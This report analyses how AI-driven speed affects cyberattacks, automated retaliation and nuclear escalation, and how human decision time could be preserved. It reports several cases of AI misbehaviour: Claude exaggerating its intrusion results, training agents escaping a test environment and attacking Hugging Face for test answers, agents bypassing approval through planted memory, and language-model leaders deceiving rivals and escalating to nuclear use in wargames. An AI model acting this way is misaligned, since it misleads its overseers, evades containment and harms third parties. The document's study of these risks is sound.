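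| Fully patching a flaw (median) | 43 days | SecurityWeek |
| Spies' time inside a network before anyone notices (median) | 122 days | Kutscher |

The two average breakout times are close, and both companies' figures imply an average of about 48 minutes in 2024. Record times are less informative, because one unusual case can set them. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) found that in its fastest cases intruders took 72 minutes from first access to data theft, while ReliaQuest recorded one theft that took 6 minutes.

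A simple model shows how delay makes a defence more likely to act too late. Suppose the average breakout takes 29 minutes and an intruder who has not yet broken out is equally likely to do so in any minute. The chance that the intruder breaks out within *t* minutes is then 1 − e^(−*t*/29). A defence that acts in 4 minutes is too late 13 percent of the time. If it must also wait 10 minutes for a person's approval, it is too late 38 percent of the time.

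ReliaQuest, which sells automated defence, describes 16 hours as both the average and the upper limit for manual work. But the case for automation doesn't depend on that figure, because in the same model a team that needs only an hour is still too late 87 percent of the time.

AI explains only part of the acceleration. Often one criminal group breaks in and another demands the ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between a break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than 8 hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in, which requires better preparation but not faster decisions. Kutscher also says AI did not directly cause the breaches of 2025, most of which still came from human and organisational failures.

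Faster human decisions would probably do little to speed up software patching. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31 percent of breaches now start with a software flaw, more than start with stolen passwords. In the first half of 2026, 88 percent of the attacks CrowdStrike observed on flaws with published demonstration code came within 48 hours of the code's publication. Yet the median time to patch a flaw fully rose from 32 days to 43 in 2025. People don't need 43 days to decide to install a patch, so most of the delay presumably comes from testing, scheduling and a shortage of staff. Even instant installation would sometimes be too late. Kutscher estimates that attackers start using a flaw, on average, a week before its patch comes out.

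Kutscher contrasts criminals, who want quick results, with espionage groups, who try to stay hidden for as long as possible. The difference matters for agreements between states because the fastest figures above mostly describe criminals. But a government could spend months getting into a rival's power grid and then switch it off in seconds, so defenders might have months to find the intruder but almost no time to respond once it acts. Microsoft (2026) warns in its full annual report that states are using access to critical infrastructure to prepare for later operations.

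### From a hacking contest to real attacks

In August 2016, seven machines competed in Las Vegas in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge, a hacking contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Without human help, they searched unfamiliar programs for flaws, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. Installing a repair took a program offline for a round, so the machines had to weigh each fix against the interruption. The winner, Mayhem, earned its makers $2 million, then finished last in a contest against human teams.

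In DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, teams built systems to find and repair flaws in widely used open-source software. According to DARPA, the finalists' systems found 54 flaws planted by the organisers and repaired 43 of them. They also found 18 real flaws already in the software. The systems took an average of 45 minutes per task, but that speed does little to protect an organisation that takes 43 days to install a repair.

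The next month, the AI company Anthropic detected a real espionage campaign in which attackers used its model Claude. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful.

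Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from studying a network to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. If four hours of Claude's work needs ten minutes of human attention, one person can supervise 24 intrusions at once without making any decision faster.

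Claude also made the attackers' work harder by exaggerating its success. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so people had to check its results. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Attackers have automated more since then. CyberScoop describes an attack in late June 2026 in which an AI agent broke into a network, encrypted and destroyed data and delivered the ransom note, although it did not perform every step. The security company Sysdig, which discovered the attack, calls the attacker JadePuffer. In a laboratory test that Microsoft describes, two advanced models, Mythos and GPT-5.5, each took over a simulated company network with no defenders in 32 steps, without human help. GPT-5.5 also completed a similar test by Britain's AI Security Institute, which estimates that a person would need about 20 hours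 to do the same.

According to Help Net Security's *AI is giving attackers a head start, Microsoft warns* (2026), Microsoft finds that in most campaigns people still choose the targets, make the operational decisions and carry out the most complex intrusions. The company expects this to change soon.

### Blocking, disabling and retaliating

Whether an automatic response is dangerous to other states depends on whose computers it affects.

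The safest response is to block an intruder inside one's own network, for example by disconnecting a computer or locking an account. Microsoft (2025) describes a ransomware attack on a global shipping company in February 2025. The company's defences stopped it 14 minutes after first detecting it, and 68 seconds after the attackers began encrypting files. If such defences make a mistake, they might lock employees out or halt a port, which can be serious. But most of the harm falls on the network's owner, and no foreign government has a reason to think it is under attack.

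Disabling the attacker's server abroad is riskier. Attackers often work through computers they have hijacked, so the server might belong to a school or a hospital that knows nothing about the attack. That country's government could also regard the interference as an attack on its territory. And the attacker may move to another server.

Retaliation means damaging something the attacker values, as punishment or as a warning. It is the most dangerous of these responses. It is also usually the least urgent, because it does not remove the intruder from the victim's network and a government can still do it a week later.

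Anthropic started blocking the espionage campaign before it understood the whole operation. It banned the attackers' accounts as it found them during the ten days it took to map the campaign. A system that retaliated within seconds would have to act on far less information than Anthropic had after ten days, and Anthropic had the advantage of seeing how the attackers used its own product.

### How MonsterMind could hit the wrong country

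*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* uses MonsterMind, a US National Security Agency project, as an example of automated retaliation. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, told Wired in 2014 that the system would block foreign cyberattacks, the safest of these responses, and could also strike back without a person's involvement, the most dangerous. He worried that attackers could disguise their location, and gave the example of someone in China making an attack look Russian and the United States hitting a Russian hospital in reply. The public evidence that MonsterMind could retaliate comes from Snowden's account, so the example is more useful for showing how such a system could fail than for establishing what the agency built.

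Suppose hackers in state C take over computers in state B and use them to attack state A. A's software correctly traces the traffic to B and automatically disables the computers it came from, some of which run a hospital. B's software detects a real attack from A and responds. A and B are now attacking each other, and neither has acted against the hackers in C. As with the drone swarms and the reflected sunlight, every signal after the first mistake is accurate.

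Even very accurate software would sometimes retaliate against the wrong country if a state used it often. If it identifies the attacking country correctly 99 percent of the time and retaliates 200 times a year, the chance of at least one wrong retaliation in a year is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87 percent. This calculation assumes that errors are random and independent, but a state that wants two rivals to fight can deliberately cause an error when it would do the most harm.

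An attack might also happen without any government ordering it. According to Help Net Security, AI agents that OpenAI was training for cybersecurity work escaped from their test environment in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get the answers to a test. If they had attacked a foreign ministry that retaliated automatically, the ministry's software could have hit American computers even though no American official had ordered the original attack.

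### What could wait?

In terms of the earlier games, a mutual delay on blocking would leave both states worse off than if both stayed fast. Criminals would ignore it, and in the model above a ten-minute wait roughly triples the share of intruders who break out before the defender blocks them. The delay would not make a rival safer either, because one state's decision to disconnect its own computers does not threaten another.

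The case for delaying retaliation is much stronger. A government that waits a day can check who attacked it, ask the other government for an explanation and choose a different response. The attackers in the Anthropic case kept people at the main decision points and still broke into several organisations. This suggests that a state could require human approval for its own operations abroad without giving up much.

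A state could adopt this delay alone, since it can usually retaliate later whatever its rival does. An agreement would still add some protection because both states would wait. If state A retaliated against state B by mistake, A would have time to admit the error before B hit back. If only A has promised to wait, a mistake by B is less likely to start an exchange, but B could still respond immediately to a mistake by A.

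Disabling a foreign server is harder to judge, because delay can cause harm. Suppose a worm, a program that spreads by itself, takes instructions from a server abroad, and the number of infected computers doubles every ten minutes. If the victim waits an hour before disabling the server, 64 times as many computers are infected. The danger is plausible. According to Help Net Security, a report published in June 2026 showed that AI-driven worms are feasible with current technology. During the delay, the victim could block the worm at home and ask the company hosting the server to shut it down. That would work less well if the company or a government protected the attackers, so a strict delay might need an emergency exception. But a government could claim an emergency whenever it wanted to act quickly.

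A rule about actions that "cross borders" would also have to consider who owns the computers. A bank in London should be able to shut down its own server in Singapore immediately. If an attacker has hijacked a hospital computer in London, automatic retaliation against that computer could do as much harm as it would abroad, though with less risk of war.

Human approval is also not enough by itself. Microsoft reports that its specialists, who attacked AI systems to test them, found cases in which the systems got past approval steps because someone had planted a false policy in their memory. Whoever approves a cross-border operation therefore needs evidence from outside the system that recommends it, much as the Patriot crew needed a second source of information about the Tornado.

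Supporters of fast retaliation can reply that a delay weakens deterrence, because attackers may expect a government to back down or lose evidence while it waits. A government could reduce doubt about its response by announcing in advance that it will respond once it knows who is responsible. But this works only if the government expects to be able to respond later. A state that thinks intruders have reached its nuclear command systems may fear losing that ability within minutes.

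## Does faster conventional war make nuclear war more likely?

Like cyberattacks, missiles and drones with ordinary warheads can threaten a state's nuclear command systems. They can also destroy radars, headquarters and missile launchers. Horowitz argues that as conventional war speeds up, a nuclear power may fear losing so quickly that its leaders have no chance to make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. Edward Geist, a nuclear specialist at RAND, warned in a 2018 World Economic Forum article that AI could make people "think they're going to lose if they hesitate".

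Governments can respond to this fear in two ways. With launch on warning, a state fires its nuclear missiles when its sensors report an incoming attack, before anything has exploded. With pre-delegation, leaders authorise commanders in advance to launch in certain circumstances, such as losing contact with the capital. According to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in some circumstances. Both policies make retaliation more certain but also make it easier to start a nuclear war by mistake.

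### How long a leader has to catch a mistake

Suppose a state plans to launch on warning and its sensors detect missiles 30 minutes before impact. Its analysts need 3 minutes to process the warning, and its forces need 7 minutes to receive an order and launch, so the leader has 20 minutes to decide. If the sensors detect the missiles only 15 minutes before impact, the leader has 5 minutes. Halving the warning time cuts the decision time by three quarters because the other steps still take 10 minutes.

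Suppose the warning is false and staff take 5 minutes on average to find the error. In the model used earlier for network intruders, the chance that they still haven't found it is about 2 percent after 20 minutes (e^(−20/5)) and about 37 percent after 5 minutes (e^(−5/5)).

A state that is willing to absorb an attack before responding doesn't have to decide before the weapons land. If the warning is false, its leaders will see that no attack came. But they can accept waiting only if they are confident in their second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That requires enough weapons to survive, along with someone who could order their use.

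Pre-delegating launch authority to commanders also removes the leader's deadline, but more people can then launch wrongly. If 20 commanders each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so during a crisis, the chance that at least one does is about 2 percent.

New weapons are already reducing the time leaders have to respond to an attack. In *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*, an essay for AI Frontiers, Singer (2026) writes that leaders traditionally had roughly 15 to 30 minutes to verify an attack and choose a response, and that hypersonic glide weapons cut this to less than ten. These weapons can manoeuvre around sensors, so defenders detect them later, though they aren't much faster than older intercontinental missiles. A state whose satellites can see the launch should lose less time than one that relies on ground radar. Singer adds that hurried leaders tend to fix on the first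 ideas they hear. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days and later dropped them.

### Five missiles on a screen

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system Oko reported an American nuclear attack. The officer on duty, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, had five missiles on his screen, according to the World Economic Forum article. Technicians told him that they could not find the missiles with radar or telescopes, and he doubted that the United States would start a nuclear war with only five. He correctly declared a false alarm.

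Accounts differ on what he told his superiors. Horowitz writes that he reported a malfunction, while Schwartz and Horowitz write that he decided not to pass the warning up the chain of command. Both could be true, since he could have reported a malfunction without reporting an attack.

It is harder to say how close the world came to war. Horowitz thinks nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. But the Soviet leadership would have decided whether to retaliate, and they might also have asked why the radars showed nothing. The incident is good evidence that a warning system can convincingly report an attack that isn't happening, but weaker evidence that Petrov alone prevented a war.

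Petrov was also judging the alarm in peacetime. If a system gives one false alarm a year and the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. During a fierce conventional war, the chance of a nuclear attack in a given week might be 5 percent, while the chance of a false alarm that week would still be about 2 percent. About 70 percent of alarms would then be real. A leader could reasonably believe one, but launching in response would start a nuclear war by mistake more than one time in four.

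Conventional fighting could also remove the evidence that Petrov relied on. If the enemy had already bombed or jammed the radars, the fact that they showed no missiles would not have suggested a false alarm. During a war, five missiles might also have looked like a limited strike.

People can also bias a warning system toward what they already fear. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike, and fed it selected data that tended to confirm Soviet beliefs about American aggression. Schwartz and Horowitz say this bias contributed to another scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer.

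### What Perimeter automated

The Soviet Union developed a system called Perimeter, or "Dead Hand", to ensure retaliation even if an attack killed its leaders. In Schwartz and Horowitz's account, someone first had to switch it on. Sensors then monitored radiation, ground shaking and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they detected one and the system could not communicate with the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz adds that, by most accounts, the system would also fire rockets that broadcast the launch order.

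Experts disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) cites it as a precedent for automating launch decisions. If the account above is right, Perimeter is a better precedent for automating the transfer of authority, because an officer still had to act.

Perimeter responded to explosions, so a false warning like Petrov's could not have triggered it by itself. It may have made launch on warning less tempting, since a leader who trusted the system could wait, knowing it would retaliate even if he died. But a fast conventional war could make Perimeter more dangerous. An enemy might cut the leadership's communications in the first hour, which would satisfy one of the system's two main conditions before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. After that, a single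 accidental or misidentified explosion could be enough to transfer launch authority.

### The arguments on both sides

In his 2026 article, Horowitz says there is too little evidence to tell whether AI will make nuclear forces more or less stable, so he sets out the arguments for each.

Early warning is an obvious use for AI, because software can be good at recognising patterns such as a missile launch. But there is no large collection of real nuclear attacks to train it on, so developers would have to use simulated ones. An enemy might also hack the software or feed it false signals. A government that trusted the software completely might remove the officers who check its warnings, and any who remained might trust it too much to question it. Horowitz counters that militaries want their systems to work and test them strictly. Leaders also dislike limiting their own options, and tired or badly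 trained people make mistakes as well.

AI could also help an attacker find nuclear weapons. Drones could follow mobile missile launchers, and sensors in narrow seas could detect submarines on their way to the open ocean. Horowitz replies that an attacker who finds a launcher may still fail to destroy it, because the launcher can move while the attacker sends its location to a weapon and the weapon travels. Underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly.

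A disarming strike would also have to work almost perfectly. Suppose a state has 50 mobile launchers and an attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance of destroying all 50 is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. Even at 99 percent per launcher, the chance is only about 61 percent. But a government may not know how good its rival's tracking is, and Horowitz notes that a government's behaviour depends on what it believes. Rendall and colleagues warn that even unjustified fears of a first strike could make states quicker to fire.

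Some states might put nuclear weapons on uncrewed vehicles. In 2018 Vladimir Putin described an underwater drone, now known as Poseidon, that could carry a large nuclear weapon. In theory it could wait near an enemy's coast for years, although observers disagree about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. Nobody would be aboard to notice if something went wrong. But a country with few bombers or submarines might feel more secure if some of its weapons could stay at sea or in the air for months.

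The last argument, from Horowitz, is that the speed of conventional war could itself push states towards launch on warning and pre-delegation, and that time pressure makes people rely on quick, intuitive judgements. But nuclear powers already plan for losing a conventional war, and a quick defeat doesn't necessarily destroy their ability to retaliate, because a missile submarine can fire back however quickly the army on land is beaten.

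This counterargument is weaker when nuclear and conventional forces share command systems. Suppose an attacker clears a path for its aircraft by bombing a radar that is also used to detect nuclear missiles. The defender may think a nuclear strike is coming. Horowitz and colleagues call this inadvertent escalation, in which a state acts deliberately without realising that it is crossing a rival's red line. Fast targeting makes such escalation more likely. American forces hit 1,000 targets on the first day of the Iran war. If one in a hundred targets in a similar campaign were a shared system, the attacker would hit ten in a day, perhaps before either government understood what that meant.

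### Which states would take the risk?

Horowitz expects, as in his 2019 work with colleagues, that a state's choices will depend mainly on how confident it is in its second-strike capability. A state that is sure it can retaliate gains little from automation that might fail. He thinks this could explain why American officials seem unenthusiastic about putting AI at the core of nuclear operations. He suggests that powers that feel more vulnerable, such as North Korea or Pakistan, might find automation more tempting.

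Horowitz's theory fits the incentives well, but he acknowledges that it still has to be tested. Russia is a difficult case for the theory because he attributes its interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons to its conventional weakness compared with the United States, not to doubt about its ability to retaliate. That weakness might lead Russia to rely on nuclear weapons earlier in a war.

If the theory is right, though, each side has a selfish reason to want the other to believe its own nuclear forces are safe. A navy that gets much better at hunting missile submarines may gain an advantage at sea but also push its rival towards launch on warning.

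Horowitz's model of early overconfidence followed by distrust also implies that the danger will change over time. While officers trust a new system too much, they may accept its false alarms. During the later "trust gap", they might ignore a tool that could have exposed a false alarm. In the American Civil War, for example, Union generals kept familiar muzzle-loading rifles when better breech-loading and repeating rifles were available, which probably hurt their army's performance. Eventually, experience brings trust into line with how well the technology works.

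He thinks a technology is riskiest when people are excited enough to deploy it but it still has serious safety problems. He also thinks a little too much distrust may be useful in missile warning, as a hedge against believing the machine too easily.

The model is weaker in the nuclear case because people need feedback to learn how much to trust a system, and warning officers get little of it. A driver learns within weeks when a navigation app tends to be wrong, but a warning officer might see one serious false alarm in a career, or none. Simulated alarms can only include failures that someone thought of. Nuclear forces could therefore trust a system too much or too little for a very long time. The model also doesn't predict how long each stage will last, so it is easier to apply after an accident than before one.

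### When faster machines give leaders more time

Faster detection and processing could help prevent a mistaken launch. In the earlier example, a leader with 15 minutes of warning had 5 minutes to decide. If software eliminated the 3 minutes of processing, the leader would have 8 minutes, and the chance that a false alarm went undiscovered would fall from about 37 percent to 20 percent.

That benefit depends on the software not raising more false alarms. If it raised twice as many, slightly more would go undiscovered than before, because 20 percent of the doubled number is 40 percent of the original number. As with a ship's radar, the gain also disappears if the military uses the extra time to fire sooner.

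### Would a leader give up the decision?

Singer thinks no government is likely to let AI decide on nuclear war. His main reason is that leaders are confident in their own judgement and would not give up the most important decision of their lives. Authoritarian rulers would be even less willing, he argues, and in China the authority to launch belongs to the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party.

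Militaries also have less use for AI in nuclear decisions. Conventional forces need it to find targets that move and hide, but most nuclear targets are large, and planners choose them in advance. The AI Frontiers essay cites a study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from the Chinese military, none of which concerned nuclear decisions. The study covers only published requests, so it might miss a secret nuclear programme.

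Rendall and colleagues are less confident that every nuclear power would keep people in charge. They think automated decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Horowitz adds that autocrats who distrust their officers might want fewer people between their order and the launch.

These views conflict less than they seem. An autocrat could want a machine that carries out his orders without relying on officers, because it gives him more power, and still reject one that decides for itself, because it takes power away from him. Singer's argument is also weakest in the situation Perimeter was designed for. A leader who refuses to share the decision while he is alive might still want a machine to act if an attack killed him, since he would then have no power left to lose.

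Even if Singer is right about who decides, people could still start a nuclear war because they had too little time to think. He thinks arms control should focus on weapons that reduce decision time, such as hypersonic missiles, and calls measures to keep AI away from nuclear weapons purely symbolic. Those measures would be more than symbolic if any state is considering a new Perimeter.

### Are automated threats more believable?

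A leader might also give up control on purpose, to frighten a rival. Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one driver throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other must swerve or crash. An automated launch system could have the same effect, because a computer won't call off a launch to protect its country unless someone programs it to.

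Three survey experiments in Britain tested how people respond to nuclear threats made during a conventional war. Participants read that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030, and that Putin had vaguely warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a version in which he threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain and other European countries at the first sign that NATO had used them. Putin kept control of the launch in one form of this threat, and an AI system would launch automatically in the other. Participants estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should defy the threat.

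The first experiment, in September 2023, had 800 participants from the general public. After the vague warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, and 54 percent supported crossing it. After an explicit threat of either kind, 56 percent thought Russia would probably use one, and 45 percent supported crossing the line.

Automation made the explicit threat more believable. On average, participants who read about the AI system put the chance of nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read that Putin would decide. Twenty percent of the first group strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the second.

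The wording of the first experiment favoured this result, because it stated that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for a second experiment with about 1,060 members of the public in February 2024 and a third with 117 members of Parliament that October. Each experiment produced some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or more effective, but the researchers call this evidence "somewhat inconsistent". Members of the public, but not the politicians, also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely.

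Participants also read that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was on. A real government might lack that confirmation and could dismiss the threat as a bluff. The experiments tested whether it matters who makes the decision, not whether speed matters, since Putin promised an immediate launch in both explicit versions.

A more effective threat can still leave the state that makes it much worse off if it also makes nuclear use more likely. Suppose, with invented numbers, that NATO defies a human-controlled threat half the time, and that Putin then launches in one case out of ten. The chance of nuclear use is 5 percent. If automation makes NATO back down more often, so that it defies the threat only 40 percent of the time, but the machine always launches when it does, the chance rises to 40 percent. That is eight times as high, and false alarms would add to it.

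### Language models as national leaders

Some researchers have tried to learn how AI would behave in a crisis by letting language models play the leaders. An early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), had eight imaginary nations choose among 27 actions, from peace talks to a nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) reused the game to test whether simple changes would make a model less aggressive. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) introduced a different game, in which two nuclear powers confront each other.

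| Study | Models | Number of games | Role of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rivera and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Llama-2-Chat, GPT-4-Base | 150 (ten for each model in each of three scenarios) | 14 turns of one day each |
| Elbaum and Panter | Mistral-7B | Ten for each setting | 14 turns of one day each |
| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21, with 329 turns in total | No stated deadline in 9 games; a deadline, counted in turns, in 12 |

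Rivera and colleagues scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation. In the scenario that began without a conflict, GPT-3.5's average score per nation rose from about 10 to 26. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never used nuclear weapons. Nuclear actions made up around 0.2 percent of the total for GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat, and about 7 percent for GPT-4-Base, which lacked the safety training the others had.

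These models are now old, and the study is most useful as a warning that a model's behaviour can depend heavily on its training. The game tested only judgement, because actions took effect without delay and no model had less time to think than another.

Elbaum and Panter deliberately chose a small model with little safety training. When they lowered its "temperature", a setting that controls how random its answers are, from 1 to 0.01, its average escalation score fell by 48 percent. Telling the model to think about ways to de-escalate before acting reduced the score by 57 percent. Nuclear actions, which had averaged 0.08 per nation in each game, disappeared.

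The paper concludes that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature. Its results do show that users have some control over how aggressive a model is, but ten games are too few to rule out a rare disaster. Even a model that used nuclear weapons in 26 percent of games would get through ten games without using them about one time in 20. Users could presumably also change the instructions to make a model more aggressive. Like the study it builds on, the paper tested judgement and not speed.

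Payne's models had more freedom to deceive each other. On each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had made the move was told that the change was unintended.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 20 of the 21 games. All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because the game's accidents escalated its less extreme nuclear moves. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. After a nuclear threat or attack, the other side de-escalated only 25 percent of the time.

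The rules probably account for some of this because they rewarded escalation. The side that chose the more escalatory action gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Singer also objects that such games assume a leader has already handed the decision to AI or will follow its advice. Payne agrees that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but thinks their reasoning matters because militaries already use AI to support decisions.

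GPT-5.2 played very differently under a deadline. Against the other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in every game with one. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all six would have been in deadline games about 3 percent of the time. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not be the only cause.

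These deadlines were set in turns, not minutes, and GPT-5.2 went through the same steps of reasoning before every move. It escalated because it was about to lose for good, not because it had less time to think. Payne's game therefore doesn't test machine speed, but it is relevant to the fear Horowitz describes, in which a state expects to lose before it can do anything else. The RAND wargame had fast weapons and human players, but it didn't separate the effects of fear and haste either. An experiment that did so would have to give people the same warning and the same prospect of defeat, and vary only how many minutes they had to respond.

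## What could a limit on speed require?

Without such an experiment, nobody can say how much extra time would keep a crisis from becoming a war. People who want to slow automated weapons have still suggested several kinds of rule. Some give a person longer to consider each attack, while others limit how many attacks a weapon can make or how close it can come to a rival's forces. Only the five-second figure in this table comes from a real proposal. The other numbers are invented for illustration.

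| Kind of limit | Example | What it slows or restricts | What it would probably exempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum delay | Five seconds between a machine's recommendation and the attack | Each attack | Defences against incoming missiles, rockets and shells |
| Cap on attacks | Ten attacks per activation, or 20 an hour | The total number of attacks | The same defences |
| Human approval for named actions | A person must approve any attack on a crewed ship | Only the named actions | Everything not on the list |
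| Distance between forces | Armed drones stay 10 kilometres away from a rival's | The start of a clash | Straits and borders too narrow for the distance |
| Circuit breaker with a hotline | Automated attacks stop after five losses in a minute, until commanders have talked | A clash that is already growing | Defences against incoming missiles, rockets and shells |
| Nuclear firebreak | Warning software has no connection to launch systems | The step from conventional to nuclear war | Purely conventional operations |
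| Limits on duration, area and scale | A drone may search for targets for 30 minutes within a 2-kilometre square | How long and how widely a weapon acts on old instructions | Possibly nothing |

### The five-second floor

Jacqueline Viteznik, a policy analyst at ARI, has made the most concrete proposal. She asks the US Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The rule would cover attacks on people, vehicles, ships and aircraft when time is not critical, but not defences against munitions already in flight.

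Commanders could waive the delay when a mission required it, or set a longer one, for example where many civilians live nearby or the type of target is easy to misidentify. ARI expects the rule to put American forces at little disadvantage, because they already work with slow networks and the people supervising Aegis and Patriot already have a few seconds to intervene.

The exemption for missile defence is necessary, but it works only if the machine identifies its target correctly. The Patriot computer in Kuwait classified the Tornado as an incoming missile, so the delay would probably not have applied. Even if it had, it would not have given the crew more time, because they already had a minute, 12 times the minimum delay.

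Exploding drones are hard to classify too, because each one is both an aircraft and a munition. If the rule treats them as munitions, it exempts two drone swarms shooting at each other, which is the clearest case for slowing down. If it treats them as aircraft, a ship under drone attack has to wait five seconds before firing. The rule could let a ship fire at once on a drone diving towards it but make it wait before attacking one that is circling. Software would then have to tell diving from circling, and it may get that wrong.

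The waiver is another weak point, because a commander is most likely to use it in a crisis, when a mistaken shot would do the most harm. The proposal also doesn't specify what happens if the operator does nothing for five seconds. If the weapon then fires, an operator who was looking at another screen has in effect approved the attack.

### Do the studies support five seconds?

ARI bases its five-second figure on three other numbers. Drivers who take back control of a self-driving car need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less. In research on combat identification, delays of about ten seconds made people worse at telling friends from enemies. Five seconds is midway between three and seven, and well below ten.

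The driving figures match the results in Lu, Coster and de Winter's *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?* (2017). They showed 34 licensed drivers animated videos of a three-lane road, seen from the driver's seat. Each video lasted between 1 and 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. The drivers then placed the cars on a plan of the road and marked whether each was going slower than their own car, faster, or at the same speed.

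| What participants had to judge | When extra time stopped helping |
|---|---|
| Which lane each car was in | After 3 seconds |
| How many cars there were | After 7 seconds |
| Where exactly the cars were | After 12 seconds |
| How fast they were going, relative to the participant's car | Still improving at 20 seconds |

The findings of three and seven seconds describe the easiest parts of the task. An officer deciding whether a boat is attacking needs to know its heading and speed, and speed took longest to judge. The operator in the earlier example needed 7 seconds to identify an object and 12 to predict its path, so a five-second floor would end before she had done either.

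Lu and colleagues suspect that real drivers need even longer, because the participants were alert, knew a test was coming and watched simple traffic. They conclude that no single warning time suits every situation. They also found that people who felt short of time did not reliably do worse, so a military could not set the delay just by asking operators whether they had enough time.

Other driving research also points to more than five seconds. Lu and colleagues cite an experiment in which few drivers with 2 seconds' warning got past a hazard safely, while those with 5 or 8 seconds did considerably better. In another, drivers needed at least 8 seconds to notice that a pedestrian might be hidden as reliably as when they were already driving. People also vary so much that a delay that suits the average operator would be too short for many others. The University of Southampton's *'Takeover time'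 in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) reports that 26 people in a simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control when nothing urgent was happening.

The rules for one automated lane-keeping system give drivers ten seconds to take over, twice the five-second minimum proposed for lethal force. Even that may be too short. In the British Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025), some of the 97 people tested in simulators took longer, though nobody had told them about the limit. People using a mobile phone tended to take over quickly but often kept using it while driving, so a fast response is poor evidence that someone has understood the situation.

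Unlike a driver, an officer at a console doesn't have to grab a steering wheel, and may have been watching the same ship for an hour. Training can also help people see a lot in a glance. Lu and colleagues mention a study in which radiologists who saw an X-ray for a quarter of a second found 70 percent of the obvious cancers, compared with 98 percent when they could look for as long as they liked. For subtle cancers, the figures were 30 and 74 percent. Five seconds might be enough for an officer to notice an ambulance, but not to notice that a radio signal came from a different boat.

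The ten-second figure has much weaker support. It matches an experiment that Bryant and Smith (2011) reported in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, for the Canadian defence research agency. Each of 24 participants played a soldier at a checkpoint in a computer simulation and had to shoot enemies but not friends. They could consult a hand-held map showing where friendly soldiers were. When the map was ten seconds out of date, they still shot more than 90 percent of the enemies, but they shot far more friends, even if they knew about the lag.

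Bryant and Smith varied the age of the information, not how long people had to think. A person who waits ten seconds in front of a live display has newer information at the end of the wait, so the experiment gives no reason to keep a delay below ten seconds. Bryant and Smith also call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary".

A delay before firing could cause mistakes. A boat travelling at 40 knots moves about 100 metres in five seconds, so an officer who approves an attack based on a frozen picture may hit something else. The display should keep updating during the delay, and the system should check the target again just before it fires.

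These studies support a delay of at least several seconds, but not five seconds specifically. ARI calls five seconds a floor, below which human judgement is "presumptively unreliable" in many situations, and that is a fair reading of the driving research. But five seconds shouldn't be assumed to be enough, since 20 seconds has better support for judging how something is moving.

### What a delay does to a spiral

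In the earlier model of a flash war, each response is 1.1 times as strong as the last and takes half a second, so the fighting grows about 93,000-fold in a minute. If both sides have to wait five seconds before each attack, a response takes 5.5 seconds, so only ten fit into a minute and the fighting grows about 2.6-fold (1.1^10).

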